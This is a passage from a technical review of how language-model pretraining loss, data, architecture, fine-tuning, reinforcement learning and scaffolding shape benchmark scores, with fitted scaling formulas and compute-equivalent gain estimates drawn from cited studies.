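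Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found differences even between models of the same shape. They trained on artificial text generated by simple grammars and by another language model, so they knew the true probability of every word and hence the lowest possible loss. Near that floor all models have almost the same loss. Liu and colleagues found three ways to make such models differ on later classification tasks:

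- Models kept improving on the tasks when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones.
- Models from ordinary training did better than models trained with an extra objective, which Liu and colleagues had designed to damage transfer while leaving the loss alone.

This is possible because a classifier built on a language model uses the model's internal numbers, and two networks can compute the same probabilities from very different internal numbers. Liu and colleagues traced the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They proved that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters using small random batches of data, tends towards the flatter of the solutions with minimal loss. In their experiments, the flatter models also transferred better.

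Both studies used models that fill in missing words, and trained them further on each task before testing. The newer experiments test next-token predictors directly, and the effects mostly disappear. Du and colleagues found that three model sizes scored alike at equal loss, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw no shift when they changed depth and width. Depth may still matter up to a point. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Petty and colleagues that compared models with equal parameter counts and found diminishing returns to depth, in language modelling and in generalising to new combinations of familiar parts. According to the 2026 paper, conclusions about shape also depend on the model family and the recipe.

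Liu and colleagues' result is limited in a different way, because it may hold only for models at the loss floor, which they noted was computationally out of reach on real text. Models well above the floor may still share a curve. The result could become more relevant as developers run short of new text and train for longer on the same documents. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* included runs with up to 64 passes over the data and still found one curve, which is mildly reassuring. It did not fine-tune the models, however, so whether they would transfer equally well remains open.

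### Data against model design

If data changes g, general loss is a poor way to rank datasets. Training on a dataset also lowers loss most on similar text. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest general loss in the table above, mainly because one of the five test texts comes from The Pile, but they don't have the lowest task loss.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a September 2026 experiment by Patel and Han in their discussion of newer datasets. It compared datasets by benchmark scores instead. Patel and Han chose a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended) to UltraFineWeb (a far larger collection selected by a trained quality filter). Each recipe and dataset had its own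 best balance of parameters and tokens, and all the models used the same tokenizer. Patel and Han scored the models by their average on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

Measured by benchmark scores at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x over the 2019 data, and the 2025 model recipe gave 3.7x over the 2019 recipe. The 3.7x should come mostly from f, if the architecture results above apply here. The 12.0x may combine faster learning with a higher score at a given loss, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

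Improvements to the model recipe and the dataset looked largely independent in their effects on benchmark scores. Adding one effect for the recipe and another for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores across a grid of all 49 combinations, although each combination had only one run. The compute gains did not multiply, however. Changing both the recipe and the data gave a gain of about 15x over the six years, much less than the 44x from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x. Effects that add in benchmark points multiply in compute only if the old recipe's score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

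The largest runs used almost four million times less compute than Llama 3's biggest model, and the relative importance of data and design could be quite different at Llama 3's scale. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity. A large model can make use of lower-quality text, and it would run out of heavily filtered data and have to repeat it. Many design improvements were meant to keep large runs stable or make them affordable, so they have little chance to help in a small experiment. Both effects probably make data look more important in this comparison than it is for the largest models.

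The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText here, perhaps because scientific papers, patents and code help little on tests written in everyday English. Programming or science benchmarks might have reversed that order. The experiment also left out synthetic text and newly written expert material, and most of its datasets were different selections from the same web crawl.

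Insufficient tuning is another risk. Patel and Han adjusted the peak learning rate for each recipe but could not search all the other settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* found no usable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, and an accurate one required 256. Only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A recipe that is hard to tune can therefore look worse in small runs than it would in large ones.

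Other estimates of the effect of data vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of runs between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP that claimed a 10x gain for its own new dataset, while most older web datasets were within 3x of one another. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that improvements in data explain most algorithmic progress, but lists recent exceptions, including a new form of attention from DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks data quality may account for most of the measured progress in software. It also suggests that much of the progress comes from a few design changes whose benefit grows with compute.

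### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested this second idea by measuring loss, so their results concern only f. They first replaced the newer components of a small modern Transformer with older ones, one at a time: the activation function (a non-linear step inside each layer), the encoding of word order, the normalization, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer. Each newer component gave a gain of less than 2x, and the schedule made almost no difference.

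They then trained three kinds of network across a range of sizes. One was the modern Transformer. Another was a "retro" Transformer with four of its components returned to early forms. The third was an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. All three learned from the same web text with the same tokenizer, and the largest had 29 million parameters. With a loss floor of 1.9, the reducible losses followed these curves:

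| Network | Reducible loss at compute C |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |

The difference in exponents makes the gain depend on scale. A Transformer with compute C_T matches an LSTM with compute C when their reducible losses are equal, so C_T grows as C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72, and the gain C ÷ C_T grows as C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.9. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9x at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29x at 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute typical of notable models in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77x.

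The same calculation for the two Transformers gives a factor of only 1.1 per tenfold increase, and Gundlach and colleagues treat their gain as constant. Using plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW also had little effect on the exponent, although those runs were less stable.

A gain can also depend on scale when the network stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute developers saved by switching from Kaplan's balance of parameters and tokens to Chinchilla's. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4x at 10²² and 18x at 10²⁴, because Kaplan's rule gets further from the best balance as budgets grow. The calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants, which a later replication revised, and assumes that developers followed each rule.

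At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the budget they assign to 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360x over an LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer accounts for 352x, better balancing parameters and tokens for 3.7x, and all the changes whose gain is the same at every compute budget for about 2.6x. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total may be only about 20x, so a researcher who applied the 3,360x figure at that budget could overestimate the gain by a factor of more than 150.

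Effective compute is ambiguous even for pretraining, because the LSTM and Transformer curves are not parallel. This affects research as well as forecasting. An idea that gives 1.2x in a small test may give far more in a large run, and some ideas may hurt at small scale and help only at large scale. Researchers who test ideas only on small models could reject useful ones too early.

The estimate of 3,360x is very uncertain. By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer runs used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves have to hold over a further factor of more than 60,000 in compute. If the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays fixed and the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents changes by 25% in either direction, the estimate ranges from 485x to about 36,000x. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little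 on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues improved one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. Other unknown settings could narrow the gap further.

The ranking of two designs can depend on an assumption about the loss floor. When *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted pre-norm and post-norm with separate floors, the curves implied that post-norm would have lower loss at sizes beyond those tested. With a shared floor, pre-norm kept the lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues used one floor for all their networks. This choice has some support, because separate fits for the LSTM and both Transformers gave floors close to 1.9.

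The choice of baseline can also create the appearance of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token. The gain over an ordinary Transformer is about 2x for every model in the series, but the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The design stays the same, but each new model uses more compute, and the LSTM's disadvantage grows with compute. This apparent progress would stop if training budgets stopped growing.

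## Experiments that change fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and scaffolding

Post-training and scaffolding do not change pretraining loss, so any difference in score between systems with the same base model comes from a difference in g, the relation between loss and score. Experiments on a fixed base model can therefore measure how much these methods change g and whether loss still predicts scores afterwards.

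### Early estimates of compute-equivalent gains

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues converted published results for a range of methods into compute-equivalent gains, without running experiments of their own. In most cases they looked for a smaller model that used the method and outperformed a larger model that didn't. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain.

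One of their cases is a method for solving math word problems. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models to solve the problems and fine-tuned a second copy, the verifier, to judge whether a solution is correct. The model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had only the ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model had used about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain is at least 26x. Training the verifier took only about 0.05% as much compute as pretraining, but writing and rating 100 solutions multiplied the compute per answer by about 200. On these figures, the small model uses nearly eight times as much compute per answer as the large one.

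Davidson and colleagues interpolated to estimate the equivalent increase in compute when no suitable pair of models existed. A later project improved the verifier by having people check every step of a solution, which raised a mathematics score by about 8 points. Without this feedback, a model with roughly 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

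The table gives some of their other estimates.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training compute | Run-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine (Toolformer) | Over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | 1x |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | About 9x on several tests, less on others | None | Up to 10x |
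| Scaffold that searches over many attempts (LATS) | Over 10x in programming | None | 80x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | About 5x in science; over 67x in harder mathematics | 10% | 1x |
| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900x at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1x |

The individual figures are unreliable. A straight-line fit gave Minerva a gain of 1,700x on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 1.2 million x when the model also took a majority vote over many answers. Davidson and colleagues found some of these numbers implausibly high. They also had to use larger models that were often undertrained for their size, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is. The 9x for step-by-step reasoning depends on one such model, Google's PaLM. Using results from better-trained models, Lifland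 and colleagues estimated that gain at about 1.5x on several tasks.

The estimates are probably also too high because researchers tend to publish the tests on which a method does well. InstructGPT's 3,900x comes from the same kind of human ratings that its training optimised. Still, poor measurement alone can't easily explain why the estimates vary so much across tasks. A method that takes little compute could change g a lot on one test and not at all on another.

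### Fine-tuning and the loss at which scores start to rise

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured such a move directly against pretraining loss. They took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested each one twice. In the first test the model only saw a few worked examples in its prompt. In the second it had been through fine-tuning on the task. They then fitted a line that is flat at first and rises after a threshold:

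S = r + a × max(L* − L, 0)

Here r is the score from guessing, L* is the loss at which scores start to rise, and a is the slope after that point.

Fine-tuning raised L* on both MMLU and GSM8K, so models with higher losses could do better than chance. Among both the prompted and the fine-tuned models, those of different sizes with the same loss still scored about the same. Loss therefore remained a good predictor within this recipe, but g differed between the prompted and the fine-tuned models.

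The size of the shift depended on the amount of practice. Snell and colleagues found that L* follows

L* = c + k × (log n)^p

where n is the number of fine-tuning examples and c, k and p are fitted constants. This gives forecasters a way around the flat part of the curve. They can fine-tune the small models on different amounts of data, see where scores start to rise in each case, and extrapolate down to the handful of examples in a prompt.

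Snell and colleagues predicted L* to within 0.1 on four tests using only the 3-billion-parameter models, which still scored close to chance. These models were trained on about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold for MMLU and GSM8K, and about half of it for CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. The OLMo ladder extrapolated over a much larger range of compute, but its small models already gave useful scores.

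An error of 0.1 in loss can also be a large error in compute, as the invented curves showed earlier. MMLU has no training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and scored the models on its separate validation questions. Most developers would not train a model on questions so similar to the ones used to score it.

Nobody can check one of the forecasts, because it concerns a Llama 2 model larger than any Meta trained. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The method predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

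The second version of OpenLLaMA differed from the first only in its pretraining text. Its MMLU scores started to rise at a higher loss, with loss for both versions measured on the same C4 web text. This agrees with the earlier evidence that changing the data can change g. It also raises the possibility that some of what looks like better pretraining comes from training on text that resembles the test.

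### Task practice inside newer base models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, investigated that possibility with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report practices such as adding instructions and worked answers to the pretraining text. Other developers chose the data mixture that gave the best benchmark scores. These practices train a base model on the kind of task in the test, but they aren't cheating, because the test questions stay out of the training data.

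They estimated the newer models' advantage with the formula

S = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

where C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise, and "new" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the earlier ones. The coefficient θ is the average lead at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved a lot, some from chance level, while newer ones gained little. The newer models' remaining lead was small and no longer statistically significant.

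They also reproduced the newer models' lead by fine-tuning some of the older models on the practice material and leaving the others alone. The two groups then differed about as much as new and old models had, and giving both groups further practice removed the difference. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead when the scoring compared the probabilities of whole answers, but they did lead when the same questions had lettered options. Familiarity with the format is a more likely cause of the lead than memorised questions, and it also seemed to explain the sudden MMLU gains in OLMo 2.

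Because the comparison fixes compute instead of loss, the newer models' original lead could have come from f or from g. If they had reached a much lower loss with the same compute, they should have kept a lead after equal practice. The lead disappeared, which suggests that most of it came from g. The experiment may still hide some progress in pretraining, because developers have increasingly overtrained small models, which uses compute less efficiently and could offset the gains from a better recipe. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over 90 times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters.

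Forecasters therefore can't assume that all models labeled "base model" share the same g. Giving the models equal practice restores a more regular relation between compute and scores, but this requires suitable practice material, which doesn't exist for many newer tasks.

### How scores rise with reinforcement learning

The practice in these experiments took very little compute. Reinforcement learning can take much more, and developers have been quickly increasing the amount they use. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute, and OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between o1 and o3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures and then measures how scores change as this compute increases.

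They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 steps they had it attempt 1,000 problems held out from the same collection, 16 times each, and recorded the average success rate. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

S = S₀ + (A − S₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

In this formula, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, excluding pretraining. S₀ is the score before reinforcement learning starts, A is the score's ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

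Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It scores 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 4,000 and 56% after 9,000. A more efficient method with a B of 2 would reach 58% after 4,000 GPU-hours, but still could not pass 60%. Raising the ceiling to 70%, with B still at 1, would give 60% after 4,000 GPU-hours, and more training could bring the score closer to 70%.

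Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which training choices change the ceiling and which only change how fast a model approaches it. Calculating the last layer at higher numerical precision had one of the largest effects, raising the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Precision matters because the software that writes the solutions and the software that updates the parameters compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the training method relies on the ratio between them. Both runs started from the same base model, so pretraining loss could not have predicted the gain.

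A better loss function for the updates, larger batches of problems and a larger model also raised the ceiling. Allowing up to 32,000 tokens per solution instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, though longer solutions take more compute to generate. Other choices, such as how to average and normalise the rewards, mostly affected efficiency.

This division is not strict. After combining the best choices into one recipe, Khatri and colleagues reversed them one at a time and found that the ceiling hardly changed. They estimated from three repeated runs that the ceiling was uncertain by about 2 points. The precision fix, for instance, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, although it still helped a larger one. The gains from separate changes to reinforcement learning therefore can't simply be added together.

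The curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run closely predicted scores in the second half. This was only a twofold extrapolation, and the scores were on held-out problems from the training dataset, not on an outside benchmark. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, also followed a regular trend in that run. But in runs with small batches, benchmark scores stopped improving while scores on the held-out problems kept rising.

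*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which approximates the curve well until it starts to level off. Both fitted the training runs almost perfectly. Forecasts were very reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute used for the fit, but they varied more in programming and planning. Few runs last long enough to show where they will level off, so the ceiling is often the least certain part of the fit.

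### How the gain depends on the base model

If reinforcement learning raised every model's score by the same amount, a forecaster could fit g to base models and shift it up by that amount. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how pretraining affects the gain, using small language models that play chess. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding only completely correct solutions.

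Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the share of puzzles that a model solved at the first attempt followed

S = h(L) + b × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

where h is a fitted function of pretraining loss and C_RL is the compute for reinforcement learning. At 10²⁰ FLOP the second term is zero, and the loss alone predicts the score. The prediction was very good. The rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 in size at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss even predicted scores after heavy reinforcement learning better than it predicted scores after fine-tuning alone.

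The other constant, b, is the gain from ten times as much reinforcement learning. It was larger for models pretrained on more tokens and, to a lesser degree, for models with more parameters. Better pretraining therefore raised both the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning and the rate of further improvement, at least until a model had nearly solved a test. Since tokens mattered more than parameters, two base models with equal loss may gain different amounts from reinforcement learning if one is smaller and was trained on more tokens.

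Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a text model with 1 billion parameters, using checkpoints trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The fit across these checkpoints is evidence that g is predictable for tuned models. But within each experiment, all the models had the same recipe and kind of fine-tuning, so the result does not show that h would hold for another developer's models.

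The optimal share of total compute for reinforcement learning also rose with scale. In an extrapolation from the fitted law, it went from about 20% at the budget suited to a 50-million-parameter chess model to 28% at the budget suited to a 680-million-parameter one.

Model size has a similar but weaker effect in ordinary language models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the largest one because it could train for more steps with the same compute.

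The apparent change in g also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt. For the larger models, it barely changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised that share further. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

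*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on when it is applied. Directly after pretraining, it improved GSM8K results with either one attempt or 32. After fine-tuning on examples, it mainly improved results with one attempt. In both cases, the base model's results could give a forecaster some indication of the outcome, since models that solved more test problems within a given number of attempts also tended to solve more after reinforcement learning.

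*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that independent training runs from the same starting model tended to improve on the same problems. It compared five runs from one starting model and eight from another, using only problems that the starting model solved in at most 25 of 256 attempts. Results from other tuned models predicted these gains better than information available before any tuning. For one of the two starting models, part of the gain came from learning to end with a clearly marked final answer.

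Answer format may explain some of the most dramatic changes elsewhere. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) lists scores for the same models before and after reinforcement learning. Two of its pairs show how uneven the changes are:

| Test | First model, before | After | Second model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 81% | 92% | 77% | 89% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 8% | 77% | 46% | 80% |
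| HumanEval (programming) | 54% | 54% | 64% | 78% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 40% | 36% | 27% | 3% |
| TabFact (checking claims against tables) | 65% | 69% | 64% | 7% |

A model that solves 81% of GSM8K can probably solve more than 8% of MATH-500, so the first model may have formatted its answers incorrectly before the training. The second model's 7% on TabFact is far below chance for a true-or-false test, which also suggests a format problem. Whatever the causes, the first model gained 69 points on MATH-500 and nothing on HumanEval, while the second gained 12 points on GSM8K and lost 57 on TabFact. A single correction to g for reinforcement learning would be wrong for most of these tests.

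Gains from an earlier training stage can survive the start of reinforcement learning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) added a stage of training on task-related text between pretraining and post-training. After fine-tuning, the model scored about two points higher than an otherwise similar one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and it kept that lead through 20 steps of reinforcement learning. According to the paper, a single run this short can't show whether the extra stage increases the gain from reinforcement learning.

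### When lower loss gives a worse tuned model

Loss predicted scores after fine-tuning well in the chess experiments, where the models covered a wide range of losses. But developers often have to choose between several base models of the same size. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether perplexity helps with that choice. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by training it on another 100 billion tokens with different training objectives, source mixtures and data filters. They fine-tuned every variant on three groups of tasks and checked, for all 1,225 pairs, whether the variant with lower perplexity scored higher after fine-tuning.

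| Predictor | Common-sense questions | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Prompted score on questions with documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Always choosing the model with the worse perplexity would have been right in 62% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

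The training objectives probably explain much of this. Some variants were trained to fill in missing passages instead of always predicting the next token. Ordinary perplexity measures next-token prediction, so it favours models trained only on that task, even if the others are easier to fine-tune. Perplexity measured on missing passages predicted fine-tuned scores much better. Zeng and colleagues accept that perplexity tracks fine-tuned scores as models grow. Their result doesn't contradict this, because their models were all the same size, which removes most of the variation that makes loss useful, and the mixture of objectives adds variation that loss measures badly.

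Combining all the predictors in a trained classifier raised the accuracy to 73–75%, and most of the remaining errors were on pairs with similar scores. The better predictors also varied in reliability across pairs of objectives. A developer could use these predictors to discard the weakest candidates, but not to identify the best one with confidence.

The same problem arises when choosing a fine-tuned checkpoint for reinforcement learning. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which higher scores after fine-tuning did not reliably lead to higher scores after reinforcement learning. Loss on held-out examples and the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in many attempts were more informative. Loss can therefore be a better guide than scores, depending on which text it covers and how the candidates differ.

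Training a base model for longer can also make its fine-tuned version worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and its results were at the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

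Springer and colleagues explain this by the parameters becoming more sensitive to changes as pretraining continues. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. At first the base model improved faster than this damage grew, so the perplexity after adding noise fell. Later the damage grew faster, and the perplexity rose again. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Larger changes to the parameters made the perplexity start rising after less pretraining, while smaller ones delayed the rise but also limited what the model could learn from fine-tuning.

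The evidence from the full-sized model is weaker than that from the small ones. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones differed in more than the number of tokens. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. The number of tokens per parameter might explain this, since the smaller model's decline began at about 2,500 and the larger models had seen only about 430. If so, Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, at almost 1,900, would be fairly close to the turning point. But nobody has shown that the turning point depends on this ratio, and it also depends on how strongly the developer changes the model after pretraining.

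The chess study's text model was trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, so its steady improvement with pretraining doesn't rule out a decline much later in training. Within the usual range, lower loss from more training still leads to models that perform better after fine-tuning. For heavily overtrained small models, it may be wrong to assume that g always rises as loss falls, even when the data, architecture and fine-tuning are unchanged.

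### Scaffolding and run-time compute

Scaffolding doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't damage what the model has learned, and anyone can compare scaffolds on a finished model. Lifland and colleagues collected such comparisons for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The Reflexion scaffold has the model test its program, write down what went wrong and try again. LATS, the scaffold in Davidson's table, explores a tree of alternative attempts.

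| Scaffold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Run-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 79% | 1x |
| Reflexion | 68% | 91% | About 30x |
| LATS | 87% | 94% | About 168x |

LATS raised the weaker model's score by 39 points and the stronger model's by 15, but it removed about three quarters of the errors in both cases. Whether a scaffold seems to help weak or strong models more can therefore depend on the unit, as with compute-equivalent gains.

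The starting scores are uncertain too. GPT-4's 79% is an average of four published results that range from 67% to 87%, even though all four tested it without a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of over 10x for LATS because GPT-3.5 with the scaffold beat GPT-4 without it. GPT-3.5 with LATS beats three of the four published GPT-4 results but only equals the fourth. The run-time cost also turned out to be about twice their estimate of 80x.

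Much of the benefit of a scaffold comes from choosing among several attempts. OpenAI's older model code-davinci-002 solved 47% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt, and for 92% of them at least one of 100 attempts was correct. A method that had the model write its own tests and use them to choose a program reached 66%, with about 100 times the run-time compute. The remaining gap of 26 points came from problems for which the model could write a correct program but the method didn't select it. More attempts can raise the score substantially without any change in loss when a task has a reliable check, but much of that potential gain isn't realized when it doesn't.

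Run-time compute can replace a great deal of training if a model makes enough attempts. Davidson and colleagues cite DeepMind's AlphaCode, which generates many programs and filters them using each problem's example tests. A model with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat a model with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 attempts, although the larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute. The comparison already includes AlphaCode's other fine-tuning and selection methods, so it shows what extra attempts add to a good selection procedure.

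More recent work has moved from short programs to agents that carry out longer jobs. *Skill2Env* (2026) fine-tuned a model on automatically generated tasks and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of jobs that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. The fine-tuned model did better than the original under all four scaffolds tested, which suggests that it learned more than the conventions of one scaffold. This supports treating fine-tuning and scaffolding as partly separate contributions to g, although their gains may still overlap.

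## Regressions across released models

Few researchers can afford to retrain a frontier model several times to find out which change improved it. They can instead run regressions on released models, which cover the full range of scale and include hundreds with published scores. But these models were not built as a controlled experiment. A newer model usually has more training compute, better pretraining and better post-training, so a regression has to separate the effects of factors that increased together.

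A hypothetical example shows why it matters to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Suppose the best models gain 1 unit of capability a year while their compute grows fourfold (0.6 powers of ten). If ten times the compute adds 1 unit, the extra compute accounts for 0.6 of the yearly gain and better methods for 0.4. The methods then reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, each year. If ten times the compute adds only half a unit, compute accounts for 0.3 and methods for 0.7, and the yearly reduction is a factor of 10^(0.7/0.5), or about 25. Both explanations fit the yearly trend equally well. Only models that break the pattern, such as small models released late, can help a researcher choose between them.

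### Progress measured by loss

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Most came from about 200 papers, and 25 were their own evaluations. Each result was a perplexity on one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They put their growing values for parameters and data into the Chinchilla formula, which gives

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−αa(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−βb(Y − Y₀))

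As before, a and b are the yearly rates of progress for parameters and data. Ho and colleagues dropped the loss floor because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and they report that this made no practical difference to the rate. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The version they chose had an R² of about 0.91 on those models.

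The doubling time of effective compute is ln 2 ÷ (a + b). For example, if better methods doubled the value of a parameter and the value of a token every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. The compute needed for a given loss is estimated to have halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.8 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

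Growth in compute and data still mattered more than new algorithms. According to Epoch AI, it accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in performance, and new algorithms for 5–40%. The ranges are wide because bigger budgets and better methods arrived together, as in the invented example.

The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions with exponents that differ between architectures or change over time. These predicted the left-out models almost as well, so they couldn't tell from their data whether the assumption is right. Gundlach and colleagues found that it doesn't hold for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Since the budgets of notable models grew about 4.1x a year, that one switch could look like continuing progress. Their own reconstruction gives about 2.1x a year. They also cite Whitfill (2025),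 who argued that correcting for the correlation between compute and efficiency could cut the total gain since 2012 by about a factor of ten.

### Measured abilities in place of loss

Perplexity on old Wikipedia text is a weak guide to how well a model programs or answers exam questions. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses benchmark scores alone rather than loss. It collects the scores of 77 base models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes built to one recipe) on standard tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval.

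They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. One combination, close to an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasised mathematics and code, and a third that emphasised programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within each family, the main component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

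P = θ × log C + ν

P is the ability, and θ and ν, which set how compute converts to ability, differ between model families. For example, a family trained on better data can have more ability at the same compute. Ruan and colleagues propose that families differ only in this conversion, and that one S-shaped curve then relates ability to scores on harder benchmarks for all of them. The relation between compute and benchmark scores still has two steps, but the intermediate quantity is measured ability instead of loss.

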